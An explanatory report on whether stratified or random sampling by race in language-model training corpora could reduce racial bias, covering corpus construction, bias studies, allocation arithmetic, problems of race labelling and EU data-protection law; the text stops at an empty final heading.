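# Stratified and random sampling of racial groups in language-model training data

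## What is proposed, and what is it meant to fix?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the public web. It can answer questions, summarise documents or screen job applications. Researchers have found racial bias in these models with many different tests, and one suggested remedy is to change how developers choose the training text. A developer could draw documents at random, so that each has the same chance of selection. Or the developer could first divide the documents into racial groups and fix how much each group contributes. Statisticians call this second method, which pollsters use routinely, stratified sampling, and they call the groups strata. No published experiment appears to have stratified a web-scale collection of training text by race, so most of the evidence comes from related work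 on gender, dialect, models that pair images with text, and small language models.

### How a training corpus comes together

A model's pre-training corpus is the text on which it first learns to predict. Developers differ in the details of how they build it and keep many of those details private, but they usually follow five steps.

Collecting training data begins with a crawl, in which a program downloads a web page, then the pages it links to, and so on. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of billions of pages, and add books, computer code and encyclopaedias.

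Much of a raw crawl is menus, spam and error messages, so developers filter it next. They extract the running text from each page, keep the languages they want, and apply quality filters, which are rules or models that automatically select documents good enough to train on. A rule might discard any page with a word from a blocklist. A model might score each page by its resemblance to writing the developer already trusts, such as encyclopaedia articles.

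Developers then deduplicate the data by removing exact and near copies. The same press release can appear on a thousand sites, and a model trained on every copy tends to memorise it.

The remaining text is grouped, usually by source, and the developer then decides how much of the training text each group will supply. These shares are called the mix, and they need not match the groups' shares of the collected text. If an encyclopaedia makes up 1 per cent of the collected text and the developer wants it to supply 3 per cent of the training text, the model must train on it about three times for every pass over the rest. This multiple is called the upsampling factor.

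For training, software then splits the text into word fragments, called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Later stages, called post-training, use example dialogues and ratings of answers to turn this raw predictor into an assistant.

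Sampling in the strict sense happens at the mixing step, where someone sets the shares of the data, but earlier steps also select text. A page the crawler never reached cannot be selected, and a filter that discards one kind of English more often than another changes the shares before anyone sets them. There is evidence that this happens to African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English used by many but not all African Americans, and by some other people. (Several of the studies below call it African American Vernacular English.) *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Deas and colleagues that put AAL at between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major corpora and found that quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately.

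None of the five steps records race, so a developer who wants to set each racial group's share of the training data must first add a race label to each document. The label links the document to a racial group through its author, the people it mentions or its language variety.

### The recommendation

In *A Survey on Fairness of Large Language Models in E-Commerce*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2024) name sampling as an important source of racial bias. They say models behave in a biased way when the mix of demographic groups in the training data differs from the mix in the population. They suggest adjusting the sampling to ensure equal representation. They recommend random sampling, because it gives every data point an equal chance of selection regardless of race, and stratified sampling, for proportional representation.

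A developer cannot use equal allocation, random sampling and proportional allocation all at once. Suppose a developer needs 200 documents from a collection of 1,000, of which 900 are from group A and 100 are from group B, and group B makes up 30 per cent of the country's population. Equal allocation, or equal representation, takes 100 documents from each group. Random sampling takes roughly 180 from A and 20 from B, because it reproduces the collection's imbalance. Proportional allocation matches the population's shares, taking 140 from A and 60 from B.

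Ren and colleagues describe dividing the dataset by race and then "sampling proportionally from each stratum", but "proportionally" is ambiguous. In a statistics textbook it usually means in proportion to each stratum's size in the collection, which would give 180 and 20 again. They diagnose the problem as a mismatch between the dataset and the population, so they probably mean 140 and 60. But they do not name the population. It could be the residents of one country, the world's English speakers or the model's expected users, and each would give a different target distribution (the group shares in the finished mix).

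The paragraph offers no experiment and no method for labelling documents by race, though it would be unfair to expect a full protocol from one paragraph in a survey about shopping. It also attributes bias to prejudice already present in the text and to users who manipulate prompts with malicious intent, and changing each group's share of the data does not directly address either cause. Elsewhere in the survey, Ren and colleagues recommend collecting data from a wider range of sources and backgrounds. This would add new writing to the corpus, whereas resampling only changes how often the model is trained on writing the developer already has.

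### Three things called racial bias

Whether any of these proposals would work depends on which problem it is meant to solve. Recent studies use "racial bias" for three problems: stereotyped associations, different treatment of people whose name or dialect signals their race, and poorer service to people who write in their group's variety of a language. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

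Stereotyped associations are the easiest to connect with training text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) inserted names into 211 short biographical texts, changed nothing else, and had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about the person described. With a second experiment on dialect, the study gathered more than 4 million judgements. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with typically Black names aggressive more often than people with typically White names. Seventeen rated people with Asian names more intelligent, and 18 rated them less confident. The effects were small. The gap for aggression averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model. The largest gap for Black names was in self-discipline, at 6 points, and was significant in seven models. Of the 2,964 combinations of model,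 question and group, 116 showed gaps that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The main evidence is the agreement in direction between models from nine organisations.

Dialect had a far larger effect. Törnberg gave the models the same messages in Standard American English and in AAL. On average, the share of "yes" answers was 77 points lower for AAL when the models were asked whether the text sounded professional, and 69 points lower when they were asked whether the speaker sounded educated. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because this part of the study used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed from a documented list of AAL features, but the direction was the same in all 19 models.

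Different treatment means the model decides differently about otherwise identical people. The usual test comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 models, using real job postings and 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than candidates with Black names. That exceeds the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment had found among human employers. The thirteen later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations, but only one of the models they tested is from the older generation.

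A model can work less well for some users without making a judgement about anyone. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, once in Standard American English and once in AAL. Every model had lower overall accuracy in AAL. With written-out reasoning steps, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1 per cent of the standard versions and 88.0 per cent of the AAL versions. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for one Qwen model to 5.7 for a small Llama model. Unfamiliar spelling alone does not seem to explain the gap. In a comparison across nine smaller models, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while scrambled characters and machine translation lowered it by at most 1.23. Some results within the totals went the other way; the smaller Qwen model, for example, did better on planning problems in AAL.

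### How the direction changes with the test

In hiring, measured racial bias depends heavily on the test. In Törnberg's names experiment, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3 points on average, though most rated the same people as less self-disciplined. When dialect rather than a name signalled race, hireability fell by 30 points. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models leaned towards stereotypically White names, and some prompt sentences strengthened this preference. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in the job advertisement helped non-White candidates, while coded language about "cultural fit" hurt them.

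Some careful tests find almost no demographic bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had chosen in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. When asked in an open question what a standard audit request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that names were the only signal of race, and that in lending and triage the study could not rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier work.

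The choice of cue used to signal a group may matter as much as the choice of model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Haq and Saldías found something similar in two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), where refusals rose when users stated that they were Black but fell almost to zero when the request was written in African American Language (AAL). Anyone who rebalances a corpus and then reports that bias fell will therefore have to specify which bias they measured and which cue they used.

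### Why resampling might help

The case for the remedy starts from the fact that a model trained to predict text learns which words tend to appear together, including words for groups of people. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, explain stereotyped associations as a by-product of this ordinary statistical learning. They had models assign each word in a list to one of two groups and scored the results from −1 to 1, where 0 means balance and positive numbers mean agreement with the stereotype. Across fifteen stereotypes, five of them about race, four model families averaged between 0.41 and 0.59.

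If the associations come from the text, models trained on similar text should share them, and to a fair extent they do. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 recent models and looked for traits that the models attached to particular kinds of character more often than chance would predict. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that human raters judged harmful, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that shared pre-training data and shared post-training recipes cause the overlap, but they cannot separate the two causes with their data. The data also cover many attributes other than race, including religion, gender and income.

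The next premise is that the web is a lopsided sample of what people think and write. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of this premise. It argued that large datasets of internet text "overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints" and encode biases that can damage marginalised populations. It also argued against the common hope at the time that a big enough corpus would include everybody. By its figures, corpora grew from 16 gigabytes for the model BERT in 2019 to 745 gigabytes for Switch-C in 2021.

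Growth of that kind does not by itself make the data more diverse. If a group's writing makes up 2 per cent of what a crawler can reach and a filter will pass, then crawling ten times as much yields ten times as many of that group's documents, but they still make up 2 per cent of the total. The extra documents may be worth having, but the group's share changes only if somebody changes how documents are selected, which is what the sampling proposal would do.

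Bender and colleagues made the same diagnosis but recommended budgeting for curation and documentation from the start, and building datasets only as large as their makers can properly document. Their complaint concerned viewpoints, which matching a corpus's racial makeup to the census would not necessarily fix, because the text could still carry mostly one outlook on the people in it.

Developers must also decide which stage of a model's development to change. Apsel and Jones found that switching on step-by-step reasoning cut the average association score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.589 to 0.181, with no change to the training corpus. Llama 3.3 stayed at 0.46 when they did the same. Gao and colleagues think post-training produced the reversal they saw in hiring. If so, changing the later stages of training may affect a model's preference for one set of names over another more than changing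 the mix of web text would.

Defenders of the data remedy can argue that post-training only hides the associations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) searched the internal activity of three small open-weight models for a direction that tracks how expert the user seems. They report that a user's stated demographics shifted activity along this direction even where the reading level of the answers barely changed. The evidence for race is weak, because the summary of their main comparison reports no significant racial differences and the pattern varied between models.

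Adding more text from a group looks most promising as a fix for models that serve that group less well. In all nine base models that Yang examined, AAL was harder to predict than Standard English with the same meaning. The gap was about 0.56 nats per token, which means that the models gave the correct next token in AAL, on average, a little over half the probability they gave it in Standard English. Scarce training text would produce such a gap, but Yang trained no models, so it is still an inference that scarcity causes the poorer service.

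## What does stratified sampling change that random sampling does not?

Random sampling preserves each group's share of the corpus, apart from chance variation. Stratified sampling removes that variation and lets the developer choose different shares. Chance variation is already tiny in a web-sized corpus, so almost everything stratified sampling could achieve there depends on which shares the developer chooses.

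### Three ways to draw a sample

Statistics Canada's *Survey Methods and Practices* (2010) gives each unit's chance of selection in a simple random sample as $n/N$, where $n$ is the sample size and $N$ the collection size. A group with $N_h$ documents in the collection will therefore supply $n N_h / N$ documents to the sample on average.

To stratify, the developer splits the labelled collection into $H$ strata and draws a fixed number $n_h$ at random from each. Proportional allocation sets $n_h = n W_h$, where $W_h$ is the group's share of the chosen population, or $N_h/N$ if that population is the collection itself. Equal allocation sets $n_h = n/H$.

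In an invented example, a developer wants 1,000 documents from a corpus of 10,000, of which group A wrote 9,000, group B 900 and group C 100. The three groups make up 75, 20 and 5 per cent of residents in the developer's country.

| Group | Random sampling: average (range in 95 draws out of 100) | Proportional to the corpus | Proportional to the country | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 (882–918) | 900 | 750 | 333 |
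| B | 90 (73–107) | 90 | 200 | 333 |
| C | 10 (4–16) | 10 | 50 | 333 |

Random sampling and allocation proportional to the corpus give the same result on average. Stratifying proportionally only protects the developer from an unlucky draw, such as one with four documents from group C. Equal allocation is harder because group C has only 100 documents. A survey agency with too few people in a stratum would interview all of them and use the remaining interviews in other strata. A model developer can instead train on the same 100 documents three or four times.

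### How much chance variation is there to remove?

If a group makes up a share $p$ of a large collection, its share of a random sample of size $n$ has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's share and $p$.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a dialect classifier to look for African American Language (AAL) in several corpora. In C4, a filtered web corpus that Google used to train its T5 model, the classifier identified 280,604 of 365 million documents as AAL, a share they report as 0.07 per cent. Suppose a developer draws a billion documents at random from a much larger crawl with the same share, so that $p$ is 0.0007. The standard error is then about 0.00000084, or 0.12 per cent of $p$. The expected number of AAL documents is 700,000, and 19 draws out of 20 would contain between about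 698,400 and 701,600. Stratifying to the corpus's own shares would remove this variation of a fraction of a per cent and give exactly 700,000, but the developer would have to label the entire crawl first.

This arithmetic holds when the developer draws documents one at a time. Large corpora are stored in shards, files that each hold many documents, and sampling whole shards is quicker. Deas and colleagues sampled shards from DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus. From about 105 million documents, they estimated the AAL share at 0.01 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.004 percentage points. By the formula, the margin would have been about fifteen times smaller if they had drawn the same number of documents one at a time, probably because documents in the same shard resemble each other. Stratifying would help more here than it does with single draws, but shuffling the documents before the draw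 would also help and needs no race labels.

Survey statisticians stratify to estimate a quantity, such as average rent, precisely. With random sampling, the variance of the estimate is $(1-f)S^2/n$, where $S^2$ measures how much rents differ across the whole population and $f = n/N$ is the fraction of the population sampled. The textbook chapter *Stratification* shows that proportional allocation replaces $S^2$ with the average variance within strata, which is smaller whenever the strata have different average rents. Proportional allocation is never worse than random sampling by this measure, though Statistics Canada warns that the gain is slight when the strata have similar averages.

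When statisticians oversample a small group, they correct for it afterwards. In one of Statistics Canada's examples, a survey samples 200 of 1,000 urban residents and 50 of 100 rural ones. Each urban answer then counts for five people and each rural answer for two, so the overall figures reflect the actual population. Someone who rebalances a training corpus skips this correction because they want to change each group's share of the data.

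### Whose shares should the corpus match?

*Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (Shah, Schwartz and Hovy, 2019) distinguishes the source population, whose text trained a model, from the target population, on whom the model will be used. Selection bias is a mismatch between the two, so the same corpus can be biased for one use and fine for another. The paper's standard example is software that labels parts of speech. Researchers trained much of it on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the 1980s and 1990s, which were a good sample for processing the *Journal* itself. But the software tends to make more errors the more a writer differs from the newspaper's typical author of the time, a middle-aged white man.

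A general-purpose language model has no obvious population for its training data to match. The data could match the collected corpus, but random sampling already does that without extra work. It could instead match everyone who writes online. That would correct for losses from crawling and filtering but preserve any inequality in who gets to write, and there is no register of online writers by race to match against.

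A country's residents are the most practical target population, because a census publishes counts by race. But an English-language crawl contains writing from Lagos and Delhi as well as Chicago, and American racial categories fit much of that writing badly. They fit the world's population even worse, and using it as the target would change the mix of languages as well as races.

The model's users come closest to what Shah and colleagues mean by a target population. Developers seldom know their users' race, though, and the user base changes over time. Matching the training data to current users is also circular. If a group has stopped using a model because it works badly for them, they will get less text in the training data.

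Sampling groups in proportion to their actual shares may be the wrong goal, even when those shares are counted accurately. Shah and colleagues give the example of computer science, where matching the actual share of women would teach a model the existing imbalance. When people cannot agree on an ideal distribution, Shah and colleagues suggest agreeing on a direction of change instead.

Whether stratified sampling raises or lowers a group's share can depend on how the text is labelled by race. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) searched RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, for racial terms close to the names of 18 diseases. Terms for Black people made up 45.7 per cent of the racial terms found, against a population share of 12.05 per cent. Terms for White people made up 37.7 per cent, against a population share of 57.8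 per cent. Some of the excess may come from "black" used as a colour, and writers often mention race only when the person is not White. Still, a developer who labelled this text by the people it mentions and then matched it to the census would cut the Black share by almost three-quarters. If the developer labelled by dialect instead, text in African American Language (AAL) would have to increase many times over to reach the same 12 per cent.

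### Proportional and equal shares of the US population

The table shows three allocation rules applied to the US Census shares that Hansen and colleagues reproduce. The Hispanic category includes people of any race, and the other categories exclude Hispanic people.

| Group | Census share, and so proportional allocation (%) | Equal allocation (%) | Square-root allocation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.84 | 12.5 | 34.8 |
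| Hispanic | 18.73 | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| Black | 12.05 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Asian | 5.92 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Multiracial | 4.09 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Native American | 0.68 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Some other race | 0.51 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.19 | 12.5 | 2.0 |

The argument for proportional allocation is that it counts every resident equally. Its weakness is that the smallest groups contribute very little of the data, with only about one document in 526 coming from Pacific Islanders. Hansen and colleagues warn that matching only population shares could further erase such groups from model outputs, and they say no clear "ideal distribution" exists.

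The lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* recommend equal allocation for comparing groups because it can make each group's estimate about equally precise, though it makes the estimate for the whole population less precise. The corresponding argument for a language model is that it should serve every group about equally well, and so needs a decent amount of text from each. But equal allocation gives Pacific Islanders 66 times their population share and White Americans about a fifth of theirs.

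The effect of stratified sampling also depends on the number of categories, even when the underlying writing is the same. With these eight, equal allocation barely changes the Black share, from 12.05 to 12.5 per cent. If the developer drops the multiracial and "some other race" categories, the share rises to 16.7 per cent. If the developer keeps them and splits the Asian category into six national origins, making 13 strata, the Black share falls to 7.7 per cent, well below proportional.

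Survey statisticians have formulas for minimising error on a fixed budget, but when they need estimates for small groups they often compromise between proportional and equal allocation. Statistics Canada gives the example of an opinion survey of 768 people across two cities and a rural area, which has 7,500 of the region's 657,500 residents. Proportional allocation gives the rural area nine interviews, too few to estimate much. Making each stratum's sample proportional to the square root of its population raises that to 55, and the last column of the table applies the same rule to the census. Another compromise, given in *Stratification*, is to divide part of the sample equally among the strata and allocate the rest proportionally. Dividing a tenth equally would raise the Pacific Islander share from 0.19 to 1.4 per cent and lower the White share only to 53.3 per cent.

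The survey argument for oversampling small groups does not fully apply to training corpora, because they are so much larger than surveys. Nine interviews are too few to be useful, but 0.19 per cent of a billion documents is 1.9 million. Proportional allocation may be adequate in a very large corpus if a model's competence with a group's writing depends mainly on the amount of that writing, but it would still leave small groups poorly served if competence depends on their share of the corpus.

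### Reweighting, and what happened when researchers tried it

A developer can reach a target distribution by changing which documents go in or how much each one counts. Shah and colleagues note that resampling often means discarding text from the over-represented group. In the invented corpus, Group C has 100 documents and should supply 5 per cent of the total. Without repeats, the largest corpus that matches the country's racial makeup therefore has 2,000 documents, and the developer would have to discard the other 8,000.

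Reweighting keeps all the documents, but the developer multiplies each one's contribution to the training error by its group's target share divided by the group's current share. The weights are 5 for group C, 2.2 for group B and 0.83 for group A. Over a long training run, giving a document a weight of 5 has roughly the same effect as training on it five times.

Pollsters do something similar, called post-stratification, when they learn a population's make-up only after collecting the answers. Statistics Canada illustrates it with a company of 78 employees, where 15 people answer a questionnaire about smoking. One of the three men and seven of the 12 women smoke. If every answer counts equally, an estimated 53 per cent of the staff smoke. The agency then learns that the company has 42 men and 36 women. Weighting each man's answer to represent 14 people and each woman's to represent three lowers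 the estimate to 45 per cent. The correction is right in principle, but the new estimate depends heavily on three men's answers. If one more of them had smoked, it would have been 63 per cent.

Researchers who use social media to study public health have tried this with race, but they first had to estimate users' race. In *Using county demographics to infer attributes of Twitter users*, Mohammady and Culotta (2014) trained a model on tweets with known locations, paired with the demographics of the counties they came from. The model estimated individual users' race with 80 per cent accuracy. In *Reducing Sampling Bias in Social Media Data for County Health Inference*, Culotta looked for ways to measure and control for selection bias when estimating county health statistics from social media. According to Shah and colleagues, this work showed that researchers can use outside data to adjust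 for a community's make-up, including gender and race.

*Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* later tested the standard correction techniques on four such prediction tasks and found no improvement, and often worse predictions. The main cause seems to have been that some groups had too few users to support a reliable estimate. The researchers' own version, adapted for sparse groups, did better. None of this work involved training a language model, and predicting a county's health is a much narrower task, but the results suggest that correct group shares are not enough if a small group is represented by too little text.

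### Text that is not there to sample

Statistics Canada calls it undercoverage when part of the target population is missing from the list used to draw the sample. For example, a Canadian survey of household income gave people in institutions and people with no fixed address no chance of selection, so its conclusions do not apply to them. If a group's writing never reached the corpus, $N_h$ is zero for that group, and weighting cannot change that.

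It is harder to notice that a group is partly missing from the data than that it is missing entirely. Giving the group's documents more weight works if the people who wrote them resemble the members who are missing. If much of the African American Language (AAL) on the open web is song lyrics, giving it ten times the weight multiplies the lyrics but adds no new everyday conversation.

Filters can also create such gaps. Deas and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist. By their counts, the blocklist removed 37 per cent of the documents classed as AAL, compared with about 8 per cent of all documents. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common AAL feature before filtering and much rarer in the AAL that remained. Deas and colleagues therefore suspect that the filter affects AAL speakers differently by region and class. A developer could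 recover the removed documents from the unfiltered crawl, but not by resampling the filtered one. Someone would have to collect speech and writing that never reached the public web.

Quota sampling in market research has a similar problem. Interviewers fill a fixed number of places for each group with whoever is willing to talk. The sample has the right proportions, but Statistics Canada warns that the method "disguises potentially significant selection bias". A racially balanced corpus drawn from a web crawl can hide the same kind of bias, because the crawler and filters determine which of a group's documents are available to fill its quota.

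## What would a race label on a text describe, and may a developer assign one?

A developer who wants to fill a quota for a racial group has to decide which documents belong to it. A document has no race of its own, so its label has to come from people connected with it, such as its authors, the people it mentions, the speakers of its language variety or its intended readers. The same document can belong to different strata depending on which of these the label describes. The choice also has legal consequences in the European Union, where companies may not process data that reveal an identifiable person's race unless an exception applies.

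### Four documents under four labels

Suppose a crawler collects four pages: a white reporter's article about a Black burglary suspect, a dishwasher manual, a forum thread in which thirty football fans argue under pseudonyms, and a fan site where a white Polish fan has typed out a Black American rapper's lyrics.

| Document | Author's race | Race of people mentioned | Language variety | Intended audience |
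|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | White | Black | Standard American English | The newspaper's readers |
| Dishwasher manual | Unknown, probably several writers | Nobody mentioned | Standard American English | Anyone with the dishwasher |
| Forum thread | Up to thirty authors, all unknown | Players of several races | Varies from post to post | Other football fans |
| Rap lyrics | Black (the rapper) or White (the fan) | Depends on the song | African American Language (AAL) | Listeners of any race |

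A White reporter's news story about a Black suspect is White text if the label describes the author and Black text if it describes the suspect. If a developer labelled texts by the people they mention and then raised the share of Black text, the model would train on more crime reports about Black suspects. If the developer labelled by language variety instead, it would train on more lyrics. A manual written by a Black engineer could enter the Black stratum only under an author label, and only if someone knew the engineer's race.

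A crawler usually saves a forum thread as one document, so a single author label cannot describe everyone who wrote in it. The developer could split the thread into posts and label each one, but then the model would train on answers without their questions.

A text's language variety is a poor guide to its author's race. Many African Americans do not use AAL, or do not use it at work. A Black lawyer's brief, for example, will almost always be in Standard English. Some of the AAL-like text that Deas and colleagues found in training corpora came from companies' social media accounts.

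### Text with no usable label

Much web text has no usable race label of any kind. Product listings, software documentation and weather reports are mostly in standard English, address a general audience and mention nobody's race. Any human authors are often anonymous or part of a team. Even text about people seldom states their race.

The developer has to decide what to do with these documents, and every option has a drawback. Suppose that only 5 million documents in a corpus of 100 million have a usable label. If the developer matches those 5 million to the US census, Black text makes up 12.05 per cent of them, which is about 600,000 documents, or 0.6 per cent of the corpus. Filling 12.05 per cent of the whole corpus would take about 12 million documents, more than twice the number with a usable label.

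Discarding the unlabelled text would produce the right shares but remove 95 per cent of the corpus. Counting all the unlabelled text as White would treat standard English as White by default and put the Black engineer's manual in the wrong stratum.

### Why racial categories are unstable

Even a developer who could interview every author would have to choose a definition of race. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field et al., 2021), which covers natural language processing research, distinguishes the race a person identifies with from observed race, which is what other people take them for, and reflected race, which is what they believe others take them for. For example, a woman with a Black father and a White mother might identify as Black, while strangers take her for Latina and she assumes they see her as White.

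Field and colleagues conclude that race has no "ground truth" labels. A developer can still compare a classifier's output with how people describe their own race, but agreement would only show that the classifier predicts self-identification. Observed race is often the better measure for studying discrimination, since people discriminate according to the race they perceive.

Language researchers have used a narrow set of stand-ins for race. Field and colleagues reviewed 79 papers on race from the main archive of computational linguistics. Nine used a collection of tweets that links words to US census groups, or the accompanying model. Eleven used lists of names, and ten used explicit phrases such as "Black woman". None of these sources records how people identify themselves. Deas and colleagues also used the tweet model to find AAL, although the model's makers did not intend their data for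 inferring anyone's race.

The most popular name list draws partly on a 1998 experiment in which introductory psychology students judged whether names were more likely to belong to White or Black Americans. Researchers who later adapted the list dropped some of the Black names for being too rare in their text data. Others then reused the shortened list without mentioning the missing names. Name lists also work badly for older authors, because Black and White American children did not have distinctly different names before the 1970s.

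When papers state where their racial categories come from, they most often cite the US census. The census treats Hispanic as an ethnicity rather than a race, but surveys suggest that two-thirds of Hispanic people consider being Hispanic part of their racial background. The US census first let people choose more than one race in 2000. Brazil's census includes *pardo*, a category for people of mixed ancestry that has no close American equivalent.

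An English-language crawl mixes text from all these places. The hip hop lyrics that Deas and colleagues found in the C4 corpus include a passage with the words "You go dey hear". This looks like Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language of West Africa, so an American label for the passage's author or dialect would probably be wrong.

A single race label also hides differences within a group. If most of the text in a Black stratum is rap lyrics by men, the developer can fill the quota while including hardly any writing by Black women. Field and colleagues criticise language research for analysing race or gender but rarely both. A developer could stratify by both, but using two genders would split the eight census groups into 16 strata, and the smallest groups already have little text.

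### Which label suits which bias

If a model understands AAL less well than Standard English, the useful label is language variety. Field and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Blodgett and colleagues in which software that analyses sentence structure performed poorly on AAL after training on White mainstream English. An author's race matters here only to the extent that it predicts how the author writes, and adding the Black lawyer's briefs would do little to help a user who writes in AAL.

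Author labels make more sense for filling gaps in a model's knowledge. People write about what interests them, and Field and colleagues argue that a model trained on Wikipedia learns about the topics that interest Wikipedia's editors. Surveys suggest that those editors come mainly from white-majority countries. More text by Black authors might fill some of the gaps, even if all of it were in standard English.

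To weaken stereotypes, a developer needs to know whom a text describes. Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models*, call stereotyping a representational harm, in which a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, and distinguish it from unfair allocation of resources or opportunities. A mention label can identify documents that describe a group but not how they portray it, so a burglary report and an obituary that mention the same group would get the same label. Raising a group's share of mentions could therefore strengthen a stereotype.

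Author labels may also help reduce stereotypes. Felkner and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that text written by members of a marginalised community can reduce a model's bias against that community. They studied bias against LGBTQ+ people, and it is uncertain whether the result holds for race. Race is the subject of 15 per cent of the papers in the survey, compared with 48 per cent for gender.

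Audience labels are the rarest of the four, though they are the most relevant to whom a model serves. Field and colleagues argue that nobody can assess a language system's harms and benefits without testing it on text "generated by and directed to people of different races". They mention a project to build a chatbot that explains heart failure to Hispanic and African American patients. Few web pages name their intended readers, but some publications do. A developer could apply one label to everything from a Black newspaper such as the *Chicago Defender* without guessing any individual's race.

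### What European law allows

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It binds companies established in the EU, and companies elsewhere when they process such data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless one of ten exceptions applies. In the preamble, the lawmakers state that using the term "racial origin" does not mean they accept theories of separate human races.

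A guess about a named author's race very probably falls under this prohibition. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* describes a ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 9 to data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A dialect score attached to a named author could reveal race in this way. A score for a page with no identifiable author is safer, but people can often find out who wrote a sentence by pasting it into a search engine.

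Most of the exceptions are hard to apply to a web crawl. Getting explicit consent would mean contacting millions of writers. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. A blogger who writes about being Black has arguably done this, but the burglary suspect has not, because the reporter published his race. Someone who posts in AAL has published their dialect, which people of several races share. The exceptions for research and for substantial public interest both need a basis in EU or national law.

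The EU created such a basis for bias correction in the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2025) examines the original provision, Article 10(5), which applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers "other AI systems and models", a category that includes general-purpose language models.

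Since 27 July 2026, then, a language-model developer may process data about race where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The developer must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
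- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the developer documents that access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
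- The developer's records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have worked.

Ruling out other data seems the hardest of these conditions to meet for a developer who wants to label a whole corpus by author. The developer would have to explain why it could not use text from consenting AAL speakers, synthetic text, or dialect labels with no link to an individual. It would also struggle to show that author labeling is strictly necessary, since nobody has shown that the method works at this scale. Because outsiders are not allowed to see the data, the developer could not release an open corpus with the author labels attached.

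In January 2026, European data-protection authorities recommended that lawmakers clearly limit the permission's scope and keep the strict necessity test, according to the National Law Review.

Article 4a adds to the GDPR's ordinary rules, which still apply. Those rules require companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, so an author could challenge a wrong race label. Companies must normally also tell people that they hold data about them. If that would take disproportionate effort, they need not contact each person, but they must still protect people's interests, for example by publishing a notice.

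Article 10 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers how providers of high-risk systems collect, prepare and examine their data, requires them to look for bias. Article 4a creates no such duty for most language models. Article 10 also requires datasets to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but it does not specify what share each racial group should have. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Article 10 duties start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

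The AI Act also bans some systems that infer race, but the ban has little bearing on text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only systems that categorise people by biometric data, such as facial images. Official guidelines exempt labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

The rules may change again. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a European Commission proposal that would allow some processing of sensitive data in AI systems where removing the data is not feasible. The proposal would not obviously cover race labels that a developer adds on purpose. As of 1 July 2026, the GDPR changes still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

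### Consent, profiling and the case for measuring

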